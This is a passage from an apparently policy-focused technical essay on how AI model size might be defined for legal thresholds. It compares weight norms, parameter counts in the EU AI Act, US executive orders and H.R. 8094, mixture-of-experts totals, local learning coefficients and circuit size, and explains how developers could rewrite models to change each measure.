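The most serious weakness is that nobody has established a link between norm and capability. The studies above compare norms with the generalisation gap, which does not measure capability, since a network that has learned nothing has a gap of about zero. The Fisher-Rao norm can even be lower for a more capable network. Under squared error, ∂error/∂f is zero wherever the prediction is exactly right, so a network that predicts every reference example perfectly has a Fisher-Rao norm of zero and would satisfy any cap.

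A developer can lower a norm without losing capability, with effort that ranges from trivial to moderate. Shrinking the weights that feed normalisation layers takes one pass through the file. Duplicating neurons lowers the squared path norm but raises the parameter count. Pruning reduced the absolute path norm of ResNet-18 by several orders of magnitude and improved its accuracy.

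## Numbers of parameters

Rescaling changes the values of parameters but not their number, so the parameter count avoids the main defect of the raw norm. The count is also what most people mean when they call a model large, and developers often put it in the model's name, as in Llama 3.1-405B.

### Official texts that count parameters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its number of parameters. Such a model "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to apply across a wide range of contexts and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model had to meet every condition, so a small model fell outside the definition however dangerous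 it was. The order gave no exact figure, and a lawyer could argue for 10 billion or 20 billion.

The clause had little practical effect because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, the order's reporting duties for general-purpose models depended only on its threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June 2026, addresses some of the same subjects but does not define the "covered frontier models" it concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that identifies these models by their cyber capabilities.

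The EU's AI Act still uses a figure of one billion parameters. It appears in *Recital 98*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the recital, "models with at least a billion of parameters" that were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts) "should be considered to display significant generality". Generality makes a model "general-purpose" under the act. A recital explains a law's provisions but imposes no duties.

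The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn the billion parameters into the threshold of 10^23 operations. The Commission prefers compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. For some dense language models (those that use all their parameters on every piece of text), the guidelines give the approximation

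C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the pieces of text that the model handles.

The evidence for the conversion is eight unnamed models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, two of which are above one threshold but below the other. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, so it is above the recital's figure but below the guidelines' threshold. Model C has only 0.6 billion parameters, but its 36 trillion tokens bring it to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, so it is below the recital's figure but above the guidelines' threshold. The choice of examples also affected the result, because the Commission dropped several models below 10^23 from an earlier list on the grounds that non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. The European Commission's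 *General FAQ* describes the threshold as "not an absolute rule" and the guidelines as not legally binding.

A parameter count also appears in Annex XIII of the act, which lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The first item is "the number of parameters of the model", with no cut-off (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*). The Commission bases its decision on an overall assessment of the annex's criteria (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the act in July 2026 but left Annex XIII unchanged, according to the copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

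The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8094, a bill introduced in March 2026, uses the same threshold, defining a foundation model partly as one that "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters". A company would have duties only if its model also had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10^26 operations to train, or could pose a significant risk in areas such as national security. The Federal Trade Commission could update the figures for users, downloads and compute by regulation, but only Congress could change the parameter threshold. The bill does not define "parameter", although it defines eleven other terms.

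### Exact rewrites that change the count

The missing definition matters because several changes to a network alter its parameter count without altering the function it computes. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero to the toy network with 3 inputs, 4 hidden neurons and 2 outputs raises the count from 26 to 32. Splitting the neuron of the one-neuron network (w = 2, a = 3) in two raises the count from two to four but leaves the absolute path norm at 6.

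Factorising a matrix can lower the parameter count. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. Its rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If the rank is only 256, the matrix equals the product of a 4,096 × 256 matrix and a 256 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 2 × 4,096 × 256 = 2.1 million entries. The two factors of an m × n matrix of rank r have r(m + n) entries in total, so factorising a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lowers the count whenever its rank is below 2,048.

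Few finished models can be reduced this way. Training starts from random values and almost always leaves every matrix at full rank, so reducing the rank afterwards changes the outputs. But a developer can choose a factorised layout before training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, uses this layout for the changes it makes to an existing model. The developer can then keep the change to each matrix as a separate pair of small matrices or add it into the original. The outputs are the same either way, but at rank 16, keeping the pair separate adds 131,072 parameters for each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

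Rescaling can also lower the reported number of parameters if a weight fixed at 1 counts as a constant. With c = ½, the one-neuron network has w = 1 and a = 6, so a developer could write it as 6·max(0, x) and report a single parameter. California defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts, which arguably supports this. One weight of every ReLU neuron can be fixed in this way, at 1 if it is positive or −1 if it is negative. This makes little difference in a wide network, where a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights, a bias and 4,096 outgoing weights goes from 8,193 parameters to 8,192. The reduction is slightly larger for attention. In a model of width 4,096 with queries of length 128 and no position-dependent rotation, the free matrix A can usually turn a square block of W_Q into ones and zeros, which removes 16,384 of about 1.05 million parameters, or 1.6 per cent.

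Shared parameters can make a bigger difference to the count. A language model has one table that turns each token into a list of numbers and another that turns the final list into a score for each possible token. Some models use a single table for both. With 100,000 tokens and lists of 2,048 numbers, that table has about 205 million entries, so replacing it with two identical copies adds about 205 million parameters without changing any output. For a model near a threshold of one billion parameters, counting a shared table once or twice could determine whether the model exceeds it.

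### Number format and total bits

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The parameter count is the same in both cases, but the number of entries in the file can differ, because one entry can hold several parameters. For example, software can store two whole numbers p and q between 0 and 255 as the single number 256p + q and recover both exactly. With unlimited precision, one number could hold an entire model. Common file formats for 4-bit models already pack eight values into each 32-bit integer, so a program that counts entries finds an eighth of the true number of parameters.

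If size were measured in total bits, packing could not change it. The table compares the two units for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Version | Entries in the file | Size | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 70 billion | 140 GB | Original |
| Same values in a 32-bit format | 70 billion | 280 GB | Same |
| Two 16-bit values packed into each 32-bit entry | 35 billion | 140 GB | Same |
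| Lossless compression by 30 per cent | 70 billion | 98 GB | Same |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 70 billion | 35 GB | Slightly different |
| Rounded to 4 bits, eight values per 32-bit entry | 8.75 billion | 35 GB | Same as the row above |
| Half the weights deleted, 16 bits for the rest | 35 billion | 79 GB, with one bit per position to mark deletions | Different |

The fourth row describes an existing method, from *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2025). Some exponents are far more common than others in 16-bit models, and the method gives these shorter codes. The resulting files are about 30 per cent smaller, and the models' outputs match bit for bit. A statute could refer to the shortest file that reproduces the model, but no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary file.

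A parameter holds well under 16 bits of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they added more strings, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit rather than 16-bit precision doubled the storage but raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

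In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people and tested how many of the facts the models could reproduce. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

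These figures are limits on how much a model can store, which is only part of what a regulator would want to know, and they come from small models and artificial data. If 3.6 bits per parameter held for larger models, a model with 70 billion parameters could memorise about 31 gigabytes, whether its file took up 140 gigabytes or 280.

### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation, which rounds parameters to a shorter format, is routine. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of quantised Llama 3.1 models. The models lost essentially no accuracy in an 8-bit floating-point format and 1 to 3 per cent in an 8-bit integer format. Models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit calculations did about as well as those in the 8-bit integer format.

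A strong argument against using total bits as a legal unit is that a developer could cut the measured size by three-quarters in hours and keep nearly all the capability. Doing so would not change the parameter count.

Pruning sets weights to zero without changing the dimensions of the matrices, so it lowers the parameter count only if the law ignores zeros. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) describes a method that prunes a network layer by layer and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, without any retraining. In under four and a half hours, it removed up to 60 per cent of the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, with a negligible loss in prediction quality. That is more than 100 billion parameters. OPT-175B had fairly little training data for its size, so the method may work less well on newer models.

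Other methods delete whole neurons or layers, which leaves a smaller network without zeroed weights that might or might not count as parameters. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) used this approach to reduce a model with 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and 4 billion. They then retrained the smaller networks by distillation from the original, which took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training one of the same size from scratch. A developer whose model was slightly over a parameter limit could therefore probably get under it at modest cost.

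### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models leave most of their parameters unused when processing a given token. A dense transformer uses every weight in every layer for each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller parallel networks, called experts. For each token, a small additional network, the router, scores every expert. The token goes only to the few highest-scoring experts, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. The next token may go to different experts, so the computer normally has to keep all of them available.

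A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for any one token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active. Each of its expert layers selects 8 of 384 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

The legal texts seem to mean the total number of parameters. The executive order and H.R. 8094 both refer to what a model "contains", and nothing in the wording of Recital 98 or Annex XIII limits the count to active parameters. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice explicitly specifies the "total number of parameters", which developers report to at least two significant figures. Only the AI Office receives this figure, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get a range, such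 as 15 to 50 billion. The form has no field for active parameters, but it does have one for the computation that a benchmark task takes. The AI Office could estimate the number of active parameters from that, since generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter.

The choice between counting total and active parameters matters most for smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 20.9 billion parameters in total, of which 3.6 billion are active. It would arguably have met the executive order's threshold of "tens of billions" if all parameters were counted, but would clearly have missed it if only active ones were.

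Confusing the two counts can also put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (D). With the active parameter count as P, the formula 6 × P × D gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. With the total count, it gives 9.7 × 10^25, nearly ten times the threshold. The European Commission defines P as the total but offers the formula only for dense models. A developer who applied it to Kimi K2 with the total count would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 32.

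The active count determines the computation per token, but stored knowledge depends mostly on the total, so neither count is simply the right one. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than a dense model, even though it used just 8.8 per cent of its parameters on each token. Adding an expert that the router never selects raises the total but changes neither the active count nor any output.

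### Effective parameter counts

Several research groups have tried to convert rounded, pruned or partly idle parameters into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. They train many models and fit a formula that predicts the loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) from the model's size and training data. They then calculate the effective parameter count, which is the size of an ordinary dense model that would have the same loss.

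For precision, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) fitted such a formula in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, using more than 465 training runs and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv)).

N is the plain count. The P's are the numbers of bits used during training for the weights, the intermediate results, and the keys and values that attention stores. Each γ is a constant estimated from the experiments. If γ_w were 2.5, for example, a weight would count as 0.998 of a parameter at 16 bits, 0.96 at 8 bits and 0.80 at 4 bits. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights would then have an effective count of about 56 billion if everything else stayed at high precision, although its file would be a quarter the size of a 16-bit version.

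This formula applies to models trained at low precision. For models rounded after training, Kumar and colleagues found that rounding reduces performance more when the model was trained on more data per parameter. Two models with the same number of parameters and bits can therefore lose different amounts of performance, so a statute could not use a single conversion rate between bits and parameters.

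For pruned networks, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) trained image and text transformers while gradually deleting weights, in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. Their fitted loss is

loss = (a(1 − S)^b + c) × N^(−β) + a term for the amount of data + a constant,

where N is the number of non-zero weights, S is the fraction of weights deleted, and a, b, c and β come from the fit. Setting this equal to the loss of a dense model (S = 0) with the same data gives

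N_eff = N × ((a + c) / (a(1 − S)^b + c))^(1/β).

The fraction is greater than 1, so non-zero weights in a pruned network contribute more to performance than weights in a dense one. At 75 per cent deletion, they contributed roughly twice as much. A network with 4 billion positions and 1 billion non-zero weights would perform like a dense network with about 2 billion weights. Counting positions therefore overstates its size by a factor of two, and counting non-zero weights understates it by the same factor.

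Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) did the same for mixtures of experts in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. In slightly simplified form, they fitted

log(loss) = p·log N + q·log E + r·log N·log E + s,

where N is the size of the model without its extra experts and E is the number of experts. A dense model has E = 1, so log E is zero and the two middle terms vanish. Solving for the dense model with the same loss gives

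N_eff = N × E^((q + r·log N)/p).

In the fit by Clark's group, p and q are negative and r is positive, so the exponent shrinks as N grows, and adding experts improves larger models less. Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). Clark's group had trained every model on the same amount of data. When Krajewski's group varied the amount of data and the size of the experts, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grew with scale.

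An effective count is defined in terms of performance, so it is closer than a raw count to what a legislator cares about. But this definition also makes it a poor legal unit. Its constants depend on the layout, the data and the training method, and an experiment two years later can reverse the trend. Fitting the formula also requires measuring the loss, which a regulator could use directly. Other research derives an effective count from the geometry of the network's function.

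### The count as a legal threshold

Unlike most measures of a finished model, the parameter count is normally known before training begins, because the developer has already chosen the network's layout. But training does not change the count, so a trillion-parameter network full of random values has the same measured size as the trained model, although it can do nothing useful.

Once the law defines what counts as a parameter, anyone with the model's file and documentation can count the parameters in seconds. Someone who can only send questions to the model has no comparably simple method, and many companies keep the number secret.

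Capability tends to rise with the number of parameters when the data grows too. Recital 98 reflects this by mentioning a large amount of data alongside the billion parameters, but it does not specify how much. The amount varies widely in the Commission's examples, where Model C had 60,000 training tokens per parameter and Model A had about 870. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that many consider compute the best proxy, partly because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. It also says that partly redundant backup measures have some value, and a parameter count could be one.

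Better drafting would remove most of the easy ways to lower the parameter count. A statute could count every distinct value set by training, in this model or any model it derives from, whatever the file format and whether or not every token uses it. That wording would cover packed files and inactive experts, count a shared table once, and prevent developers from treating the weights of somebody else's model as constants. Developers might still be able to fix one weight per neuron at 1, but that would lower the count too little to matter.

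Under this wording, a developer could still prune a model and retrain it, or train a smaller model on more data. Both take real work and some compute, unlike shrinking a norm, but developers already do both commercially because smaller models are cheaper to run. A strict limit on parameters would mostly give them another reason to make models smaller.

Annex XIII is less vulnerable to this because the parameter count is only one of its several criteria, and the Commission can discount a number that a developer has kept artificially low. But developers cannot tell in advance how much weight the Commission will give the number. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that multi-part qualitative tests create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They prefer a clear threshold, though they doubt that it should be based on compute.

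## Effective dimension: how many parameters matter

The one-neuron network f(x) = a·max(0, wx) has two parameters, but its outputs depend only on their product, so there is only one independent way to change what the network does. Effective dimension counts these independent ways instead of parameters. Different definitions use derivatives, volumes in parameter space or training experiments, and their values for a large language model can differ by a factor of millions.

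### Functional dimension

*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines functional dimension by how tiny changes in the parameters affect a network's outputs. For any set of inputs, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters form a matrix, with one row for each output at each input and one column for each parameter. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can move, and the functional dimension is the highest rank that any set of inputs gives.

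For the one-neuron network with w = 2 and a = 3, the derivatives of the output with respect to w and a are ax = 3x and wx = 2x at a positive input x, and both are zero at a negative input. The inputs 1, 2 and −1 therefore give the rows (3, 2), (6, 4) and (0, 0). Every row is a multiple of (3, 2), so the functional dimension is 1 although there are two parameters. The missing direction is rescaling, because raising w by 1 per cent and lowering a by 1 per cent changes their product only from 6 to 5.9994, which is a second-order change.

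Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network has its own scaling factor and so removes one direction. If biases count as edges, as in the path norm, the functional dimension is at most

number of edges − number of hidden neurons.

The toy network with 26 parameters and 4 hidden neurons can therefore have a functional dimension of at most 22. Degenerate parameter settings have a lower dimension. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and seven parameters, in which the output also passes through a ReLU. With one choice of signs, the graph is flat and then bends twice. Two bend positions, two slopes and a height determine it, so the functional dimension is 5, the maximum for this network (7 − 2). With another choice, one hidden neuron never affects the output, so the graph bends only once and the functional dimension is 2.

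Functional dimension is 1 for every version of the one-neuron network in the earlier table of norms, including the version with a cancelling pair. But it is not invariant under every rewrite that preserves the function. Suppose we add a second neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight 0, which leaves the function unchanged. If u = 1, changing the outgoing weight would affect the output only at positive inputs, in the same way as changing the first neuron's weights, so the dimension stays at 1. If u = −1, the change would affect the output only at negative inputs, so the dimension rises to 2.

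For an ordinary wide network, functional dimension is only slightly lower than the raw parameter count, because it subtracts just one of each neuron's thousands of parameters. Rank also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a direction that changes the outputs by a billionth counts as much as one that makes them useless. The exact calculation is also infeasible for large models. For a model with a billion parameters, finding the full rank requires a matrix with at least a billion rows, and standard elimination on it takes about 7 × 10^26 operations, several times the American threshold for training a frontier model.

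### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures how much of the parameter space around the trained parameters works nearly as well as they do. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

Take a network at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

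V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

with an additional logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In a regular model, where every parameter has its own effect on the function, the loss near the minimum has the shape of a bowl. The settings within ε fill an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. It is therefore 2λ, rather than λ, that one should compare with a parameter count.

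Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ. A direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, as Ji, Wang and Sun explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

The one-neuron network with loss (aw − 6)² has two parameters, so λ would be 1 if the model were regular. The loss is below ε where |aw − 6| < √ε, which is a strip along the curve aw = 6. Near w = 2 and a = 3, the strip is about 0.55√ε wide, and its length within a fixed neighbourhood hardly depends on ε. Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. Near the rescaled version, w = 20 and a = 0.3, the strip is only 0.1√ε wide. Measures of flatness differ between the two places, but the exponent is 1/2 in both. This is half the functional dimension, as it is whenever the rank is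 constant across the neighbourhood.

The same λ appears in Bayesian statistics, which spreads probability over many parameter settings instead of choosing one. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the settings near the trained one jointly give to n training examples. For large n it is approximately

n × (loss at the trained parameters) + λ·log n.

The loss term penalises bad fit, and λ·log n penalises complexity. For a regular model, the complexity penalty is (d/2)·log n, a standard penalty for having d parameters. With a million examples, the penalty is 6.9 for the one-neuron network and would be 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters. These results concern Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions ordinary training finds.

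### What leaves λ unchanged

The proof that λ is invariant under rescaling is short and covers much more than rescaling. Let φ be any smooth change of parameters that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Near the trained point, φ multiplies small volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore satisfies

c₁·V(ε) ≤ new V(ε) ≤ c₂·V(ε).

A constant factor cannot change the exponent of ε, so λ stays the same. Nothing in the argument depends on ReLU, so it also covers the free matrix A in attention, where path norms give no help. (The underlying theory does assume a loss smoother than ReLU's kink guarantees.)

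The argument applies only if the number of parameters stays the same. Adding a useless neuron with incoming weight u = −1 and outgoing weight 0 raises λ from 1/2 to 1 if the data include negative inputs, but leaves it at 1/2 if all inputs are positive. λ therefore depends on the data distribution as well as the network.

The inverse must also be smooth, which creates a loophole. Suppose a model has one parameter w and the loss (w − 6)², so λ = 1/2. A developer could store the parameter as u, with w = 6 + u³, and set u to 0. The outputs do not change, but the loss is now u⁶ and λ is 1/6. Replacing 3 with a higher odd power k gives λ = 1/(2k), which approaches zero as k grows. A statute that defined size as the lowest λ among all equivalent versions would give every model a size of zero.

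Lau and colleagues also argue against treating λ as a measure of a function's complexity alone. They construct a model whose single parameter blends a simple function with a random lookup table. Because of the way the parameter enters the model, λ is 1/2 for the simple function and only 1/16 for the lookup table. They think λ may be less arbitrary for real neural networks, but nobody has proved this.

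### Estimating λ by noisy sampling

Mathematicians know λ exactly only for particular families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) deals with models that have two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides upper bounds for one type of small network. For anything larger, researchers estimate λ by shaking the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. The method of Lau and colleagues has five steps:

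1. Start at the trained weights and measure the loss.
2. Take a random batch of data and compute the direction that lowers the loss on it.
3. Move the weights slightly in that direction, pull them slightly back towards their trained values, and add random noise.
4. Record the loss and repeat, discarding the records from before the loss levels off.
5. Subtract the starting loss from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by nβ.

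Here n is the number of examples, and β controls the strength of the loss relative to the noise. Its theoretical value is 1/log n. To see why the result approximates λ, we can take a direction u along which the loss rises by ½hu². The noise spreads u into a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), whatever the curvature h. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. A direction that does not affect the loss gives 0, and the contributions of all the directions add up to λ.

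In practice the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't reach its final range and the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large make the sampler unstable. A very strong pull towards the trained weights outweighs the effect of the loss. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the trained ones.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations and whose exact values of λ are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters that classified handwritten digits, the estimate was about 1,000, but there is no exact value to compare it with.

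They also tested whether the estimate survives rescaling by multiplying one layer of small ReLU networks and dividing the next by the same factor. The estimate stayed the same, up to statistical error, for factors covering eight orders of magnitude. They set the sampler's step sizes by hand from each layer's rescaling factor, because the sampler would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. They describe the experiment as one easy case and do not claim to have tested invariance in general. The theorem covers λ itself, but an auditor would have only the estimate, and a developer who had rescaled thousands of neurons by different factors would have no reason to disclose those factors. For a ReLU network, the auditor could rebalance the weights before sampling, which takes little compute.

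### Estimates for language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for the Pythia models, a family of open language models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). For the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, they ran the sampler four times for 100 steps, with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step. One estimate took about three and a half hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip. The four runs together process about 26 million tokens, which takes very little compute compared with training.

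*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the same type of sampling to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. It used the samples to identify which training examples made the model favour long and heavily formatted answers, but did not estimate λ. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues cited these two studies as the large-scale uses of the method, so the method remains far from the scale of frontier models.

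The values for Pythia are hard to believe. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and they list these unrealistic values as a problem. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, but it made the sampling unstable, so they fixed nβ at 30. The choice of β should cancel out in principle, but it changes the estimates in practice, so they mainly compare estimates across checkpoints of one model, with the settings held fixed.

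Settings chosen for one network may also fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network after calibration, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from a different network.

Ji and colleagues found a more basic difficulty when they examined Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, one component at a time. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little else.

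They then avoided sampling and calculated the count from curvature. In their formula, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × sμ/(1 + sμ),

where s sets the sensitivity of the test. The contribution is close to 1/2 when μ is far above 1/s and close to 0 when μ is far below it. If the network had a clear division between parameters that matter and parameters that do not, the total would level off as s increased. It never did. Over part of the range, each tenfold increase in s raised the count about fourfold, and at higher sensitivities the growth was faster still. For this model, "how many parameters matter" has no single answer until somebody specifies how small an effect still counts.

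### Compressibility

The best evidence that the estimates capture something real comes from compression experiments by Urdshals and colleagues. They rounded the weights of each Pythia checkpoint to a limited set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. This tolerance is generous, since it lets the typical probability of the correct token fall by about 40 per cent. Checkpoints with higher estimates of λ needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 or more (1 is a perfect fit).

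That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities generally rise during training and would correlate even if λ had no special connection with compression. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The relationship was weaker when Urdshals and colleagues compressed the models by factorising their matrices. For the largest model, the achievable compression stopped changing late in training while λ continued to rise. When they removed attention heads instead, the results were too irregular for them to attempt the comparison.

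### Training in a random subspace

An older approach does not analyse the trained network at all. Intrinsic dimension, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the smallest number of adjustable values with which training still succeeds. In its usual form, the experimenter writes the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only z. The experimenter repeats this with longer lists until performance reaches a chosen level, commonly 90 per cent of what full training achieves.

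Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result that adjusting 200 values was enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90 per cent of full performance on a fine-tuning task. The finding helped inspire LoRA.

The 200 values adapt RoBERTa to one task from a starting point θ₀ that already contains everything the model learned in pretraining, so the result does not show that only 200 of its parameters matter. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how this number relates to the effective dimension of the whole model. The result also depends on the task, the 90 per cent cut-off and the scaling of the weights. Scaling matters because a random direction in the rescaled network changes the function differently from a random direction in the original.

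### Effective dimension as a legal threshold

In theory, λ has the best invariance of the measures so far, because the theorem covers every smooth, invertible change of parameters in any layout. A legal definition would still have to fix the data, the layout, the tolerance and the sampler's settings, all of which affect the resulting number. The choice of data matters most. If the reference text contained no chemistry, directions in parameter space that affect only the model's chemistry would add nothing to λ, even if the model's abilities in that subject were dangerous.

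Computing the estimate requires access to the weights, because the sampler has to change them, so it can't be done through a chat interface. The computation would be feasible for an auditor with that access. But two competent auditors could choose different settings and get different answers, and for a large model they would have no exact value to check their estimates against.

A developer could not know λ in advance either, because it describes one trained point, and in most of the Pythia models it rose steadily during training. The bound on functional dimension follows from the layout alone, but it nearly equals the parameter count and has the same defect of ignoring training.

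The link between λ and capability is weak, and its direction varies. Estimates rose as the Pythia models learned. But when Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small images, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) all lowered the estimates and improved accuracy on new images, so a cap on λ would have favoured the more accurate classifiers.

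The same experiments suggest that a developer could lower λ through routine training choices without losing anything. Storing parameters as cubes would be even easier, though a statute could prohibit such tricks by prescribing a standard layout. No statutory wording would give λ a common scale across models. Researchers get useful results from λ by comparing checkpoints of one model under identical settings, whereas a legal threshold has to apply to models from different developers, with different layouts and data.

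## Circuit size: the smallest computation that does the same job

Circuit size is the number of elementary logic operations in the smallest circuit that computes a network's function to a given accuracy. It is the same for any network that computes that function, whichever one the developer trained. Norms, parameter counts and effective dimension depend on a particular list of parameters, so they can give different numbers for the same function.

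### Gates and accuracy

A logic circuit takes in bits (zeros and ones) and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. With enough of these gates, a circuit can carry out any computation on a fixed number of bits. Neural networks work with real numbers, so Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, writes the inputs and outputs in binary and allows a small error:

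C(f, ε) = the number of gates in the smallest circuit whose output is within ε of f.

The error is normally the root mean square over a chosen distribution of inputs.

The one-neuron network from earlier computes 6·max(0, x). If x lies between −1 and 1, we can write it as a sign bit and ten binary digits. One NOT gate reverses the sign bit, and ten AND gates each combine the reversed sign with one digit, so a negative x gives all zeros. Multiplying by 6 takes no gates, because Jacot leaves the scale of the output to the step that turns bits back into a number. Ignoring the digits after the tenth changes the result by at most 6/1024, or about 0.006, so C(f, 0.01) is at most 11.

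The weights w = 2 and a = 3 play no part in this, and neither would w = 20 and a = 0.3. Splitting the neuron, adding a cancelling pair, factorising a matrix or storing a parameter as a cube leaves C(f, ε) where it was, because each of these function-preserving rewrites gives the same f. Small changes to the function matter little too. If rounding the parameters turns f into a function g that differs from it by at most δ, any circuit within ε of g is within ε + δ of f, and therefore

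C(f, ε + δ) ≤ C(g, ε) ≤ C(f, ε − δ).

Circuit size still depends on the choice of units, so a drafter would have to fix ε, the distribution of inputs, the binary format and the permitted gates. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, could count as one gate or several, depending on which gates are permitted. The drafter would also have to say whether the function outputs a language model's next token or its whole answer.

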